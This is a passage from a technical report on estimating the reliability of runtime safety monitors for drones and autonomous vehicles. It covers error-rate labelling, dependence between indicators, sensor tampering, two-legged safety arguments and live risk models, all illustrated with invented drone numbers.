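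Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, apply the method to machine-learning classifiers running on data with no recorded correct answers. The two populations could be two data centres, and if there is only one population, they propose splitting it statistically. They warn that the equations sometimes have no usable solution.

For the drone, an operator could compare two flags on city and country routes. But a camera probably makes different errors among buildings than over fields, and two flags that use the same camera are unlikely to be conditionally independent. The operator can't detect either problem from the data, because estimating the six unknowns uses all six numbers and leaves none to test the assumptions.

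### Checking a sample by hand

A more direct remedy is to establish the truth for a sample of encounters. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), on software that classifies police crash reports, stresses that how researchers draw such a sample determines which error rates they can estimate. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*, observes that medical researchers usually follow up only positive results. An operator will be tempted to do the same, since there are only 200 flags to review and 9,800 encounters without one.

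Suppose the review finds that 101 flags are correct and 99 are false. Nearly all encounters are breach-free, so this gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate: 99 out of roughly 9,900, or 1%. It doesn't give an estimate of how many breaches were missed. With a detection rate of 0.95, there would be about five missed breaches among the 9,800 encounters without a flag.

If the operator reviews 500 of those encounters at random, the most likely result is that none contains a breach. But that result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a breach rate of up to 0.6%, or about 59 missed breaches in total, so the detection rate could be as low as 63%. Reviewing more of the encounters with a stored distance close to the limit, say between 10 and 12 m, would probably find missed breaches faster, but the operator would then have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

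### Labels for a future that did not happen

A better distance measurement can't settle whether a monitor was right to predict danger and act on the prediction. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) sets out a procedure for such monitors, using the example of one that examines each manoeuvre proposed by a car's driving software and either allows it or intervenes. Analysts first write a rule for the correct output, which is that the monitor should intervene if continuing would violate a stated safety condition and otherwise allow the manoeuvre. The rule must not depend on the monitor's own score.

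If the monitor allowed the manoeuvre and no later intervention changed the course of events, the analysts can base their verdict on what happened next, which makes it a factual label. Salako and Muhammad cite a large American field trial of collision warnings in which the cars recorded data ten times a second, along with synchronised video. Analysts could use these records to tell valid alerts from false and missed ones.

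If the monitor intervened, analysts cannot observe what would have happened otherwise. A car that brakes and stays safe might have stayed safe without braking. Analysts have to reconstruct the outcome without the intervention from the data logged before it, usually by simulation, and they assign a counterfactual label based on the result.

Such a label depends on a simulation of what the car would have done and how other road users would have responded, and a pedestrian who would have stepped back in reality may walk on in the simulation. In a made-up example log from Salako and Muhammad, one intervention occurs with an object 23.1 m away and closing at 7.5 m/s, and the next with the object 22.4 m away and closing at 7.3 m/s. The time to collision is about 3.1 seconds in both cases, but one intervention is labelled correct and the other a false alarm. When cases are this similar, a small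 change in the simulation could change the label. Salako and Muhammad accept that counterfactual simulation may not be definitive, but their calculations treat the labels as correct.

When a monitor intervenes every time it fires, engineers can call an alarm false only by judging what would have happened without the intervention. They therefore know least about the false-alarm rate, and a corrected count is most sensitive to that rate. Simulations that share the monitor's assumptions make these judgments even less reliable. If analysts judge the drone's threat flags with the same constant-velocity model that triggered them, nearly every flag will look correct. Engineers can avoid the problem by running the monitor in shadow mode, where it records alarms without acting on them, provided that nothing else intervenes.

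Analysts also need to check the denominator of an error rate. Salako and Muhammad imagine a log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two misses, and express each type of error as a share of all decisions. By that measure, the monitor is wrong less than once in 10,000 decisions. But if only four of the 50,000 situations called for an intervention, its detection rate is 50%.

### Why a monitor's reliability can change

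HealthKnowledge describes sensitivity and specificity as properties of the test, independent of how common the disease is. This is true only while the mix of cases stays similar. Suppose the drone's proximity flag detects 98% of breaches in clear air and 68% in fog, and a tenth of all breaches happen in fog. The overall detection rate is 95%. If the operator opens a route along a foggy coast, where half the breaches happen in fog, the rate drops to 83% even though the monitor has not changed.

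One response is to make reliability depend on conditions. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for the object detector in a self-parking car. Its Bayesian network uses conditions such as light, rain, fog and speed to estimate how well the detector is working and how uncertain that estimate is.

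The system under observation can also change which situations the monitor must handle. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive and saved five versions of it during training. The safety monitor did not learn and stayed the same throughout. It used a laser scanner to look for obstacles and braked if a crash seemed imminent.

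Each version of the network drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, until it crashed or reached its destination. The scenarios combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed each recorded drive with the monitor switched on. They let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash and counted earlier alerts as false alarms. Without this restriction, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the hazard. In the simulator, the replay also solves the problem of counterfactual labels, because the drive without the monitor has already taken place.

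They measured coverage, the share of crashes that the monitor prevented. This is stricter than a detection rate, since the monitor gets no credit for seeing an obstacle and braking too late. In the lightest traffic, the network's own crash rate fell from 0.95 per km in the first version to 0.29 in the fifth, while the monitor's coverage fell from 76% to 57%. The second and fifth versions make the most telling comparison:

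| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Lightest | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In traffic with twice as many vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. With the monitor, the fifth version was less safe than the second at all four traffic levels. Engineers who had measured coverage on the second version and assumed it still applied to the fifth would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%.

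Some loss of coverage is harmless. Suppose a monitor stops 90% of crashes with slow obstacles and 30% of crashes with sudden ones. A car that creates 80 slow hazards and 20 sudden ones will crash 22 times, and coverage is 78%. If training removes 60 of the slow hazards, coverage falls to 60%, but crashes also fall, to 16. For the car to become less safe, training must also produce more of the hazards that the monitor handles badly. With 20 slow hazards and 35 sudden ones, the total number of hazards has almost halved, but the car crashes about 26 times. Something like this probably happened in the simulations, since the car had more crashes per km that the monitor failed to stop.

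Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. Their car was very immature. Even the fifth version, in the lightest traffic, would have crashed about every 3.4 km without the monitor. The experiment also left out crashes that a monitor can cause, such as when a car brakes unnecessarily and another hits it from behind.

Still, the result undermines the convenient safety argument that engineers can measure the monitor's coverage once and then multiply its failure rate by the hazard rate of each new version of the driving software. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to retest the whole combination whenever the learned component changes. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between significant software updates or changes in the environment. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*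 likewise notes that, when language models grade other models, researchers can reuse a grader's error rates on a new model only if they assume that the rates stay the same.

### Tampered sensors

Error rates from ordinary operation do not predict how reliable an indicator will be when someone interferes with a sensor. If an attacker can add up to 2 m to every distance that the drone measures, the proximity flag may stay off whenever the true distance is between 8 and 10 m. An operator who knew of the 2 m limit could treat any measured distance below 12 m as a possible breach, but this would cause many more false alarms.

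Yan, Kashima and colleagues (2026) develop a more refined version of this idea in *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*. Their monitor tracks an unknown drone and estimates the probability that it is inside a no-fly zone or the safety margin around it. One sensor reports every 0.2 seconds but is vulnerable to attack, while another is secure but noisier and reports once a second in the main tests.

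The monitor predicts the drone's position from the secure sensor alone, then compares the prediction with the latest reading from the vulnerable sensor. A large gap sets off an integrity alarm. A small gap doesn't rule out an attack, because noise can mask a modest bias. So whether or not the alarm has gone off, the monitor calculates the probability of intrusion for every bias that is physically possible and statistically compatible with the gap, and reports the highest. If no bias fits, it reports a probability of 1.

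Yan and colleagues prove a limit on how often this procedure reports too low a risk. At any one moment,

P(reported risk < true risk) ≤ δ + β

where the true risk is the probability of intrusion that one would calculate if one knew the actual bias. Here δ is the chance that the set of biases under consideration leaves out the real one, and β allows for error in the numerical calculation. Both were 0.005 in the tests, so the limit was 1%. The method assigns no prior probability to an attack. This is sensible, since past flights are a poor guide to what an attacker will do, but it means that the output is an upper bound on risk and not an ordinary Bayesian posterior.

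The limit weakens over a series of readings because the values of δ add up. For 150 readings at 0.005 each, the chance of at least one underestimate is guaranteed only to be no more than about 75%, which is nearly useless. To keep the limit at 1% for the whole series, δ would have to be about 0.00003 per reading, and the monitor would have to allow for a wider range of biases.

In simulated attacks, the monitor underestimated the risk in 0.03% of assessments, far less often than its guarantee allowed. A version that considered possible biases only after an integrity alarm did so in 27%, so almost all of the improvement came from considering them even when no alarm had gone off. This also made the monitor overestimate the risk somewhat, by an average of about 4 percentage points in a test with four layouts of no-fly zones. Yan and colleagues also flew a small quadrotor in an indoor arena,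 but the attacks they studied shifted positions by at most 18 mm.

The guarantee requires that nobody can tamper with the secure sensor, that the attacker's bias stays within a known limit, and that the noise follows a normal distribution of known size. Yan and colleagues tested predictions that included tampered readings. In the hardest case, the set of biases under consideration contained the real one only 53% of the time, compared with at least 99% when the prediction used the secure sensor alone.

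## When several indicators count as independent evidence

An operator will naturally trust an alarm more if the drone's proximity flag and threat flag both fire. How much more depends on whether the two flags tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that the threat flag fires in 90% of encounters with a breach and in 2% of those without one. As before, the proximity flag has a detection rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, and 1 encounter in 1,000 involves a breach. (All numbers for the drone are still invented.)

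### Independence and conditional independence

Two flags are independent if learning that one has fired doesn't change the probability that the other has. Good flags shouldn't be independent in this sense, because both respond to breaches. If two flags showed no correlation, at least one of them would probably be useless. Even if no fault connects the drone's flags, the threat flag fires in 2.1% of all encounters but in 9.6% of those in which the proximity flag fires, because breaches are more common in those encounters.

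Combining flags requires a different property. Flags A and B are conditionally independent given the true state S if

P(A and B | S) = P(A | S) · P(B | S)

for every value of S. For the drone, S is either "breach" or "no breach", so the equation has to hold for detections and for false alarms, and it can easily hold for one but not the other.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) points out that two observations can be independent given the exact value of S but not given a range of values. "Breach" is a range because it covers every distance below 10 m. Suppose the two flags err independently at any exact distance, but both are more likely to miss a pass at 9.9 m than one at 2 m. If the proximity flag misses a breach, the breach was probably marginal, so the threat flag is more likely to have missed it too.

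### When both flags fire

If the proximity and threat flags are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. The proximity flag's ratio is 95 and the threat flag's is 45, which gives 4,275 for the pair. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a breach rise from 1:999 to 4,275:999, a probability of about 0.81, compared with 0.087 for the proximity flag alone.

Now suppose that reflections in the camera sometimes create a phantom object, so the threat flag fires in half of the proximity flag's false alarms. Each flag's own error rates are unchanged, but the two flags now fire together in 0.5% of breach-free encounters instead of 0.02%. The likelihood ratio therefore drops to 171, and the belief in a breach drops to about 0.15.

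Engineers who know each flag's rates but nothing about their joint behaviour can still limit the answer with the Fréchet bounds. Take two events with probabilities p and q. They can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens at all. The probability that at least one happens is p + q minus the probability of both, and it can't exceed 1. Therefore

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

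In a breach, the two flags fire together with a probability between 0.85 and 0.90. Without a breach, the probability is between 0 and 0.01. The lowest possible likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.01 = 85, which gives a belief of about 0.078. At the other extreme, the flags never raise a false alarm together, and the belief is 1. The table shows what each assumption means for 100,000 encounters:

| Assumption | Both fire, breach | Both fire, no breach | Belief in a breach |
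|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional independence | 85.5 | 20 | 0.81 |
| Threat flag fires in half of the proximity flag's false alarms | 85.5 | 499.5 | 0.15 |
| Least favourable dependence | 85 | 999 | 0.078 |
| Most favourable dependence | 90 | 0 | 1 |

The least favourable figure is below the 0.087 from the proximity flag alone, so a second alarm can slightly reduce the probability of a breach. This happens if the threat flag is raised with every false alarm of the proximity flag but with only 85 of its 95 correct detections.

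Nearly all of the range comes from the joint false-alarm rate, because the joint detection rate can vary only between 0.85 and 0.90. Engineers can therefore remove most of the uncertainty by measuring how often the threat flag fires during the proximity flag's false alarms. That rate would be 2% if the flags were conditionally independent. If it is above about 9%, a double alarm is more likely to be false than true.

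### When neither flag fires

When both flags stay off, that is evidence against a breach, but dependence between the flags makes it weaker than it looks. If the flags are conditionally independent, both miss a breach with probability 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and both stay off in a breach-free encounter with probability 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.97. The posterior probability of an undetected breach is then about 5 in a million.

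Suppose instead that the threat flag misses 80% of the breaches that the proximity flag misses. Both flags then miss 4% of all breaches, and the belief rises to about 41 in a million. Silence from the proximity flag alone gives 51 in a million, so the second flag adds very little. With no assumption about dependence, the Fréchet bounds allow anything from 0 to about 52 in a million.

Ignoring this sort of dependence leads us to overestimate the danger when both flags fire and underestimate it when neither does. The first error mainly makes a drone swerve needlessly. The second is worse for an operator counting undetected breaches, who would expect both flags to miss 5 breaches in a million encounters when the real number was 40.

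The direction of the error also depends on how an argument combines its monitors. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, monitor the assumptions behind a mathematical proof of safety. Each monitor estimates the probability that one assumption holds, and the simplest way to combine two estimates is to multiply them, which treats the assumptions as independent. Ruchkin and colleagues describe their independence assumption as conservative "unless the assumptions share a cause of violations". For two assumptions that must both hold, this seems backwards. If each holds with a probability of 0.9, multiplication gives 0.81, but the probability that both hold is 0.9 if they are always violated together. The warning does apply to redundant sensors, where one working sensor is enough. If each sensor works with a probability of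 0.9, assuming independence gives 0.99, but the probability is only 0.9 if they always fail together.

Multiplication did fairly well in their experiments. They measured the average gap between stated confidence and the actual frequency of safe outcomes. For a car trying to climb a hill, the gap was 0.129, the same as for a formula fitted to joint records of the monitors and assumptions. For an underwater vehicle, it was 0.107, compared with 0.079 for the fitted formula, though both figures varied by about 0.03 between runs.

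### Where dependence comes from

The drone's two flags use the same cameras and perception software, and the threat flag calculates its prediction from the same distance that triggers the proximity flag. The threat flag also needs a velocity, but this isn't a separate source of information. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives a worked example in which a camera system's position and velocity errors are correlated.

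Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues write in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that assumptions about a single component are "almost always correlated". Their example is an underwater vehicle whose sonar image is blurred by murky water. The obstacle detector may miss an obstacle, and any distance it reports is likely to be meaningless. They recommend monitoring all the assumptions about a component together.

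Adding a different kind of sensor protects against some faults but not all. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) reviewed faults in cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). They note that software for combining sensors often assumes that the sensors degrade independently. That assumption is reasonable when low sun blinds a camera and leaves the radar unaffected, but it can fail when software delays or freezes the data before the readings are combined, or when vibration misaligns the sensors while each one still appears to work normally. Faults can also interact with the weather. In fog, for example, a scanning defect in a lidar may produce shifting blind spots that look like ordinary variation in the scene.

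Monitors that share training data can fail together even if they have no hardware in common. If two neural networks learned from images that included no paramotors, both may fail to recognise one. For obstacle detection on driverless freight trains, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) suggests using a neural network in one channel and conventional image processing in the other. The system reports an obstacle if either channel does.

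Even two monitors with nothing in common can fail together if the same situations are hard for both. The proximity flag detected 98% of breaches in clear air and 68% in fog, and a tenth of breaches happened in fog. Suppose the threat flag detects 95% in clear air and 45% in fog, which gives its overall rate of 90%, and that the flags err independently within each type of weather. They then miss the same breach 0.1% of the time in clear air and 17.6% of the time in fog. Overall, this happens for 1.85% of breaches, nearly four times the 0.5% obtained by multiplying the flags' overall miss rates.

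A monitor can also depend on the component it checks. For a guard that relies on a sensor using machine learning, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for an analysis of how well the design separates the two, to make sure a common cause can't disable both.

### Common-cause nodes

A Bayesian network can represent a shared fault as an extra node with arrows to both flags. The flags are then conditionally independent given both the true state and the fault, but not given the true state alone.

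For the phantom objects, the node could be a camera fault that is present in 0.49% of encounters, whether or not there is a breach, and always sets off both flags. Without the fault, the flags raise false alarms independently, at rates of about 0.5% and 1.5%. These numbers reproduce the original error rates and the belief of 0.15 after a double alarm, and they imply that the fault is present in 84% of double alarms.

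The node is more useful if the drone can check for the fault, for example by comparing two cameras. If the check finds the fault, the two alarms carry no information, and the belief in a breach returns to 0.001. If the check rules out the fault, the belief rises to 0.92, higher than the 0.81 from simple multiplication, because the fault caused many of each flag's false alarms.

Choosing the nodes and their probabilities is the hard part in practice. A network with a node for camera faults but none for fog still treats the flags as independent once camera faults are accounted for, and its output does not show that fog is missing.

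How much a false assumption of independence matters depends on how the result is used. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) tests a method that treats perception errors as independent when a hidden event corrupts several features at once. The method keeps a set of possible states large enough to hold a target share of the probability. The assumed and true distributions differed by as much as 0.74 in the probability they gave to some event, but the share of probability in the set was never off by more than 4.4 percentage points. However, the set was up to 4.6 times as large as necessary. Keeping many possible states seems to have limited the effect of the error, but a single probability of a breach offers no such protection.

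### Repeated readings

A monitor that checks the distance ten times a second produces runs of flags. Errors tend to persist from one image to the next, so the second and third flags in a run add very little evidence. If engineers treated each flag as independent and multiplied the odds by 95 every time, three in a row would raise the belief in a breach from 0.001 to 0.999 in less than a third of a second.

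The effective sample size is the number of independent readings that would give an equally precise average. If readings next to each other have a correlation of ρ, and the correlation between readings k steps apart is ρᵏ, then for a long series it is approximately

n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, 1,000 readings are worth about 53 independent ones. With ρ = 0.99 they are worth about 5.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model in which each outcome depends on the one before. It has two unknowns: the overall probability of a failure, X, and the probability of a failure immediately after another failure, Λ. In such a model,

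ρ = (Λ − X) / (1 − X)

For example, suppose a flag is on in 1% of all readings but in 90.1% of those that immediately follow a flagged one. Then ρ is 0.9, and a run of flags lasts about ten readings on average. A thousand readings would contain about ten flagged ones, which might all come from a single event.

Counting each flag once per encounter removes these runs but doesn't make the encounters independent. Salako and Zhao give several reasons why failures cluster. The inputs can drift into a region where the software fails and stay there, a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state, and conditions can get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into turbulence. They have adapted conservative Bayesian inference to allow for this clustering.

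Sometimes the correlation between encounters doesn't fade, because a badly calibrated camera affects every encounter until someone recalibrates it. If every pair of encounters has a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is n / (1 + 0.1(n − 1)), which is about 10 for 1,000 encounters. A million more encounters with the same camera would not raise it above 10. Safety performance indicators calculated over overlapping time windows have a related problem, because they count some events more than once.

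### Arguments with two legs

Safety cases sometimes support one claim with two lines of evidence, which engineers call legs. For the drone, one leg might be the record of flags, and the other a mathematical proof that its avoidance software keeps it 10 m from other objects. The second leg guards against a false assumption in the first, so it is most useful if both legs are unlikely to rest on false assumptions at once.

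Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, work through a simple example. Each leg's evidence leaves a doubt of α = 0.1 even if its assumptions are true, and the assumptions are false with a probability of 0.1. If a claim with false assumptions counts as false, a single leg gives at least 81% confidence. For two legs,

doubt ≤ α(1 − r) + r

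where r is the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. Independence makes r equal to 0.01, and confidence rises to 89.1%. If r is 0.05, confidence is 85.5%. If r is 0.1, the assumptions always fail together and the second leg adds nothing. (The formula conservatively treats two valid legs as no better than one, so confidence can't exceed 90%.)

Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the assumptions would be independent in practice. Discovering that one is false suggests that the engineers don't understand the system very well, which is a reason to doubt the other too.

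Littlewood and Wright use a Bayesian network to analyse a fuller example, in which the claim is that a safety system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. One leg of the argument is a series of tests without a failure, and the other is a proof that the software meets its specification. The tests rely on an oracle, a procedure that decides whether each result is correct. An error in the specification can affect both legs, because engineers who misunderstood what the system should do may have built the same mistake into the oracle.

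In one case, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045, more than the 0.014 that multiplying the doubts would give. In another case, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the oracle would still be right whenever the specification was wrong, the doubt after both legs is 0.0002. If the oracle would always be wrong too, the doubt is 0.098, over 400 times as much.

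Littlewood and Wright also find cases where favorable evidence reduces confidence. In one, an assessor's confidence in the claim falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure. The assessor had expected about four failures per 10,000 demands, or about seven in these tests, so the clean record suggests that the oracle is missing failures. The probability of a faulty oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%, which also makes a faulty specification more likely, and therefore a worse system.

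With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the proximity flag should produce about 100 false alarms in 10,000 encounters. A record of those encounters with no flags would be strong evidence that the monitor had stopped working.

In a stranger example, tests and a proof each raise confidence on their own, but adding the proof to the tests lowers it. Confidence starts at 80.0%. The tests alone raise it to 99.96%, and the proof alone raises it to 96.6%, but the two together raise it to only 96.7%. In the model, any system will pass a check against a wrong specification, while an imperfect system will almost never pass against a correct one. Since the assessor thinks a perfect system is unlikely, a successful proof makes a wrong specification more likely. The probability of a wrong specification is 0.04% after the tests, and adding the proof raises it to 3.7%.

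These results depend on unusual beliefs and pessimistic assumptions. Littlewood and Wright say that some of the numbers in the last example seem unlikely to match what real experts believe, and they take no position on how often such reversals happen in practice. Still, the examples show that adding another supportive leg can do harm. Littlewood and Wright found these effects by working out the formulas, and warn that engineers who only run numbers through software might miss them.

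The usual diagram of a safety case is a tree with no links between its branches, which makes shared causes hard to see. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, describe a project that discovered, after issuing its safety case, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used it. They propose labelling each item of evidence with the people and equipment involved. When they tried this on an example railway safety case with 42 items of evidence, a program flagged that one reviewer had approved a 29-page report in under three hours. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and doubting her approvals cut confidence in the top claim by 68%.

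### Testing for dependence

To test whether indicators are conditionally independent, engineers need encounters in which they know whether a breach occurred, and they have to examine encounters with and without breaches separately. If they pool them, the indicators will be correlated merely because each responds to breaches.

Conditional independence is easier to check for false alarms. The operator who reviewed 200 proximity flags found that 99 were false. Under conditional independence, the threat flag should also have fired in about two of those 99 encounters. With the phantom objects, it would have fired in about 50, a difference large enough to see without a sophisticated test.

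Joint misses are much harder to measure, because the same record would contain only about five breaches that the proximity flag missed. Even if someone found all five and the threat flag had caught every one, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate for such breaches would be 45%, compared with the 10% expected under conditional independence. Finding no dependence in so small a sample is therefore weak support for independence.

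Gleirscher and colleagues require a statistical test of independence between their two channels, no matter how different the designs are. They want the complete system to miss obstacles less than once in ten million hours, and they reach that figure by combining three two-channel modules that they assume are independent. Fog or snow could degrade the sensors in all three modules at once, so the calculation also depends on the sensors' ability to detect their own degradation.

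To check for dependence over time, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* recommends plotting a model's errors in the order the tests took place. Independent errors should show no pattern, whereas long runs of errors in the same direction suggest that something persisted from one test to the next.

Engineers can also create faults and see whether both flags go wrong. Possenti and colleagues have released software with 94 routines that add faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. The software handles each type of sensor separately, so engineers would have to coordinate the faults themselves to test a cause that affects several sensors. Such tests can show that a fault makes both flags go wrong, but engineers need operational data to estimate how often the fault occurs.

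## Estimating risk during a mission from live indicators

The calculations so far have treated an encounter as a single event that either results in a breach or does not. During a flight, the situation changes from second to second, and a flag from two seconds ago is still somewhat relevant. Several kinds of model estimate current risk from a stream of flags and other monitor outputs. They differ mainly in what engineers have to know before take-off.

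### Filtering over a hidden state

In the simplest model, the drone is always in one of two states: in danger, with something less than 10 m away, or clear. The monitor has access only to the flag, so the state is hidden. A filter keeps a running probability q that the drone is in danger and revises it at every time step. It first predicts how the state may have changed since the last step:

q′ = (1 − l)·q + e·(1 − q)

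Here e is the chance of entering danger in one step and l is the chance of leaving it. The filter then applies Bayes' rule to the flag's new output, using the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f:

after a flag: q = d·q′ / [d·q′ + f·(1 − q′)]

after a silent step: q = (1 − d)·q′ / [(1 − d)·q′ + (1 − f)·(1 − q′)]

Suppose q starts at 0.001, e is 0.01 and l is 0.2. (These numbers are invented, like all the drone's numbers below.) The proximity flag keeps its detection rate of 0.95 and false-alarm rate of 0.01. The first prediction raises q to about 0.011, because the drone may have entered danger since the last step. The flag then fires, and q rises to 0.51. In the second step, the prediction lowers q to 0.41, because the object may have moved away. The flag does not fire, and q drops to 0.034. If the flag had fired again, q would have risen to 0.985.

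The same flag gave only 0.087 in the earlier calculation for a single encounter. The difference comes entirely from e, which made danger about ten times as probable before the flag fired. If e were 0.001, the first flag would raise q only to 0.15. Because e depends on how busy the airspace is, it can't be measured by testing the camera.

The filter can also estimate future risk. After the silent step, q is only 0.034, but a drone that is clear now has about a 5% chance of entering danger within the next five steps. The chance that the drone is in danger now or will be within five steps is therefore about 8%.

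The filter assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, so it treats an object that has hovered beside the drone for a minute as just as likely to leave in the next second as one that has just arrived. It also assumes that the flag's errors are independent from one step to the next, so a phantom object that lasts for several steps would make the estimated probability of a real object too high. Engineers can add a third state, "clear, but with a phantom object in view", but they then need to know how often phantoms appear and how long they last.

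### Ranges in place of exact probabilities

The drone's model has two transition probabilities, but the models in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* have up to 152,170 possible transitions, too many for anyone to know each probability exactly. The paper therefore gives each transition a range of probabilities, which makes the model an interval hidden Markov model. Its monitor reports the highest risk that any combination of probabilities within the ranges would produce. If the drone's chance of entering danger were between 0.005 and 0.02, q would be between 0.36 and 0.67 after the first flag, and the monitor would report 0.67. The paper proves that such a monitor never reports less risk than an ideal one, as long as the true probabilities lie within the ranges.

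The ranges come from simulated runs. Each range starts at nearly 0 to 1, narrows as data arrive, and changes more when new data conflict with it. The learning procedure also compares the highest and lowest risk the ranges allow for a given series of observations, and runs more simulations of similar situations when the two are far apart. In one test, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two-thirds as many states.

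In one experiment, one robot observed another's position. A monitor with single estimated probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, though usually not by much, while the interval monitor almost never underestimated it. Averaged over all possible alarm thresholds, the interval monitor missed 70.6% of unsafe sequences, compared with 76.1% for the ideal monitor. These miss rates are high because the averages include thresholds near 1, at which almost nothing sets off an alarm. The interval monitor's average false-alarm rate was higher, at 21.4% compared with 17.0%.

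### Bow-tie models that respond to conditions

A hidden Markov model has to describe how the whole situation evolves. A bow-tie model needs only the chains of events that lead from a threat to harm, with the barriers that can interrupt them. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, made the numbers in such a diagram depend on the current state s, which includes known faults, the weather and the outputs of runtime monitors. For a single threat with two barriers, the rate of harm is

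λ = R(threat | s) × P(barrier 1 fails | s) × P(barrier 2 fails | s)

With several threats, their rates add. If λ stays constant, the probability of at least one harmful event within time t is 1 − exp(−λt).

Suppose an object heads towards the drone 0.2 times a minute. The route planner fails to keep 10 m away in 5% of these cases, and an emergency climb then fails to prevent a collision 10% of the time. The collision rate λ is therefore 0.001 per minute, which gives a 2% chance of a collision in a 20-minute flight. Now suppose a monitor detects that the camera is blurred, and the two failure probabilities rise to 30% and 20%. λ rises to 0.012 per minute, and the chance of a collision in 20 minutes rises to 21%.

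The blur flag changes the estimate because it is evidence about the barriers. A proximity flag would go elsewhere in the diagram, as evidence that the first barrier has already failed. With a clean camera and q at 0.51, the chance of a collision in the current encounter would be about 0.51 × 0.10, or 5%.

Multiplying the failure probabilities assumes that the barriers fail independently once s is known, so s has to include any cause they share, such as the blurred camera.

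Hartsell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with two threats, pedestrians and other vehicles in its path. The first barrier was the neural network that drove the car, and the second was automatic emergency braking based on radar. The network's chance of slowing down in time depended on seven monitor outputs. Six were yes-or-no flags, one for blurred images and one for blocked images on each of three cameras, and the seventh measured how unfamiliar the images were.

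To fill in the tables, the researchers ran 300 simulated scenarios in which another vehicle was the only threat. If the barrier failed in k of the n runs with a given flag on, they estimated its chance of failure as (k + 1)/(n + 2), so that a few runs without a failure wouldn't imply a perfect barrier. They then reused the results for pedestrians, because the network seemed to handle both threats equally well.

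Estimating the effect of each monitor output separately takes much less data than simulating every combination. But combining the effects requires independence assumptions, which can contradict the estimates. For two outputs, the formula multiplies the two success probabilities and divides by the overall one. Suppose a barrier succeeds 90% of the time overall, 95% of the time when the first camera is clear, and 95% of the time when the second is clear. When both are clear, the formula gives a success probability of 0.95 × 0.95 / 0.90, which is slightly more than 1.

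The estimates tracked collisions across 608 simulated runs, in which the car averaged 0.829 collisions a minute. Hartsell and colleagues compared their changing estimate with a fixed one set to that average, a demanding baseline because it uses the results themselves. The log-likelihood was −709.8 for the changing estimate and −740.7 for the fixed one. The difference of 30.9 is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, although they call it the ratio itself. It means the changing estimate made the observed number of collisions about 5% more probable per run, on average. The estimates tended to be too high when they exceeded one collision a minute.

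The second test used a simulated underwater vehicle that followed a pipeline. An obstacle within 30 m counted as a threat, and one within 5 m as a failure of the first barrier. The tables came from 350 simulated scenarios. In the example run, one thruster dropped to 60% efficiency after 45 seconds, and the estimated probability of a collision rose to 0.25. The estimate fell to 0.15 when the software shifted work to the other thrusters. Both changes were in the right direction, but their size is uncertain because Hartsell and colleagues were still checking the probabilities against large numbers of simulated runs.

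Both test systems failed often, so simulation easily produced enough data to fill their tables. In a more mature system, random simulation would produce few failures. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes methods that use the results of earlier simulations to choose the next scenes. In driving tests, 83% and 92% of the scenes chosen by two such methods were high-risk, against 66% for random sampling. However, the score that defined "high-risk" was partly ReSonAte's own estimate, so these figures don't independently confirm that the scenes were dangerous. Putting such scenes straight into the tables would also make the barriers look less effective than they are, because failures would be over-represented.

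### Bayesian networks from hazard analysis

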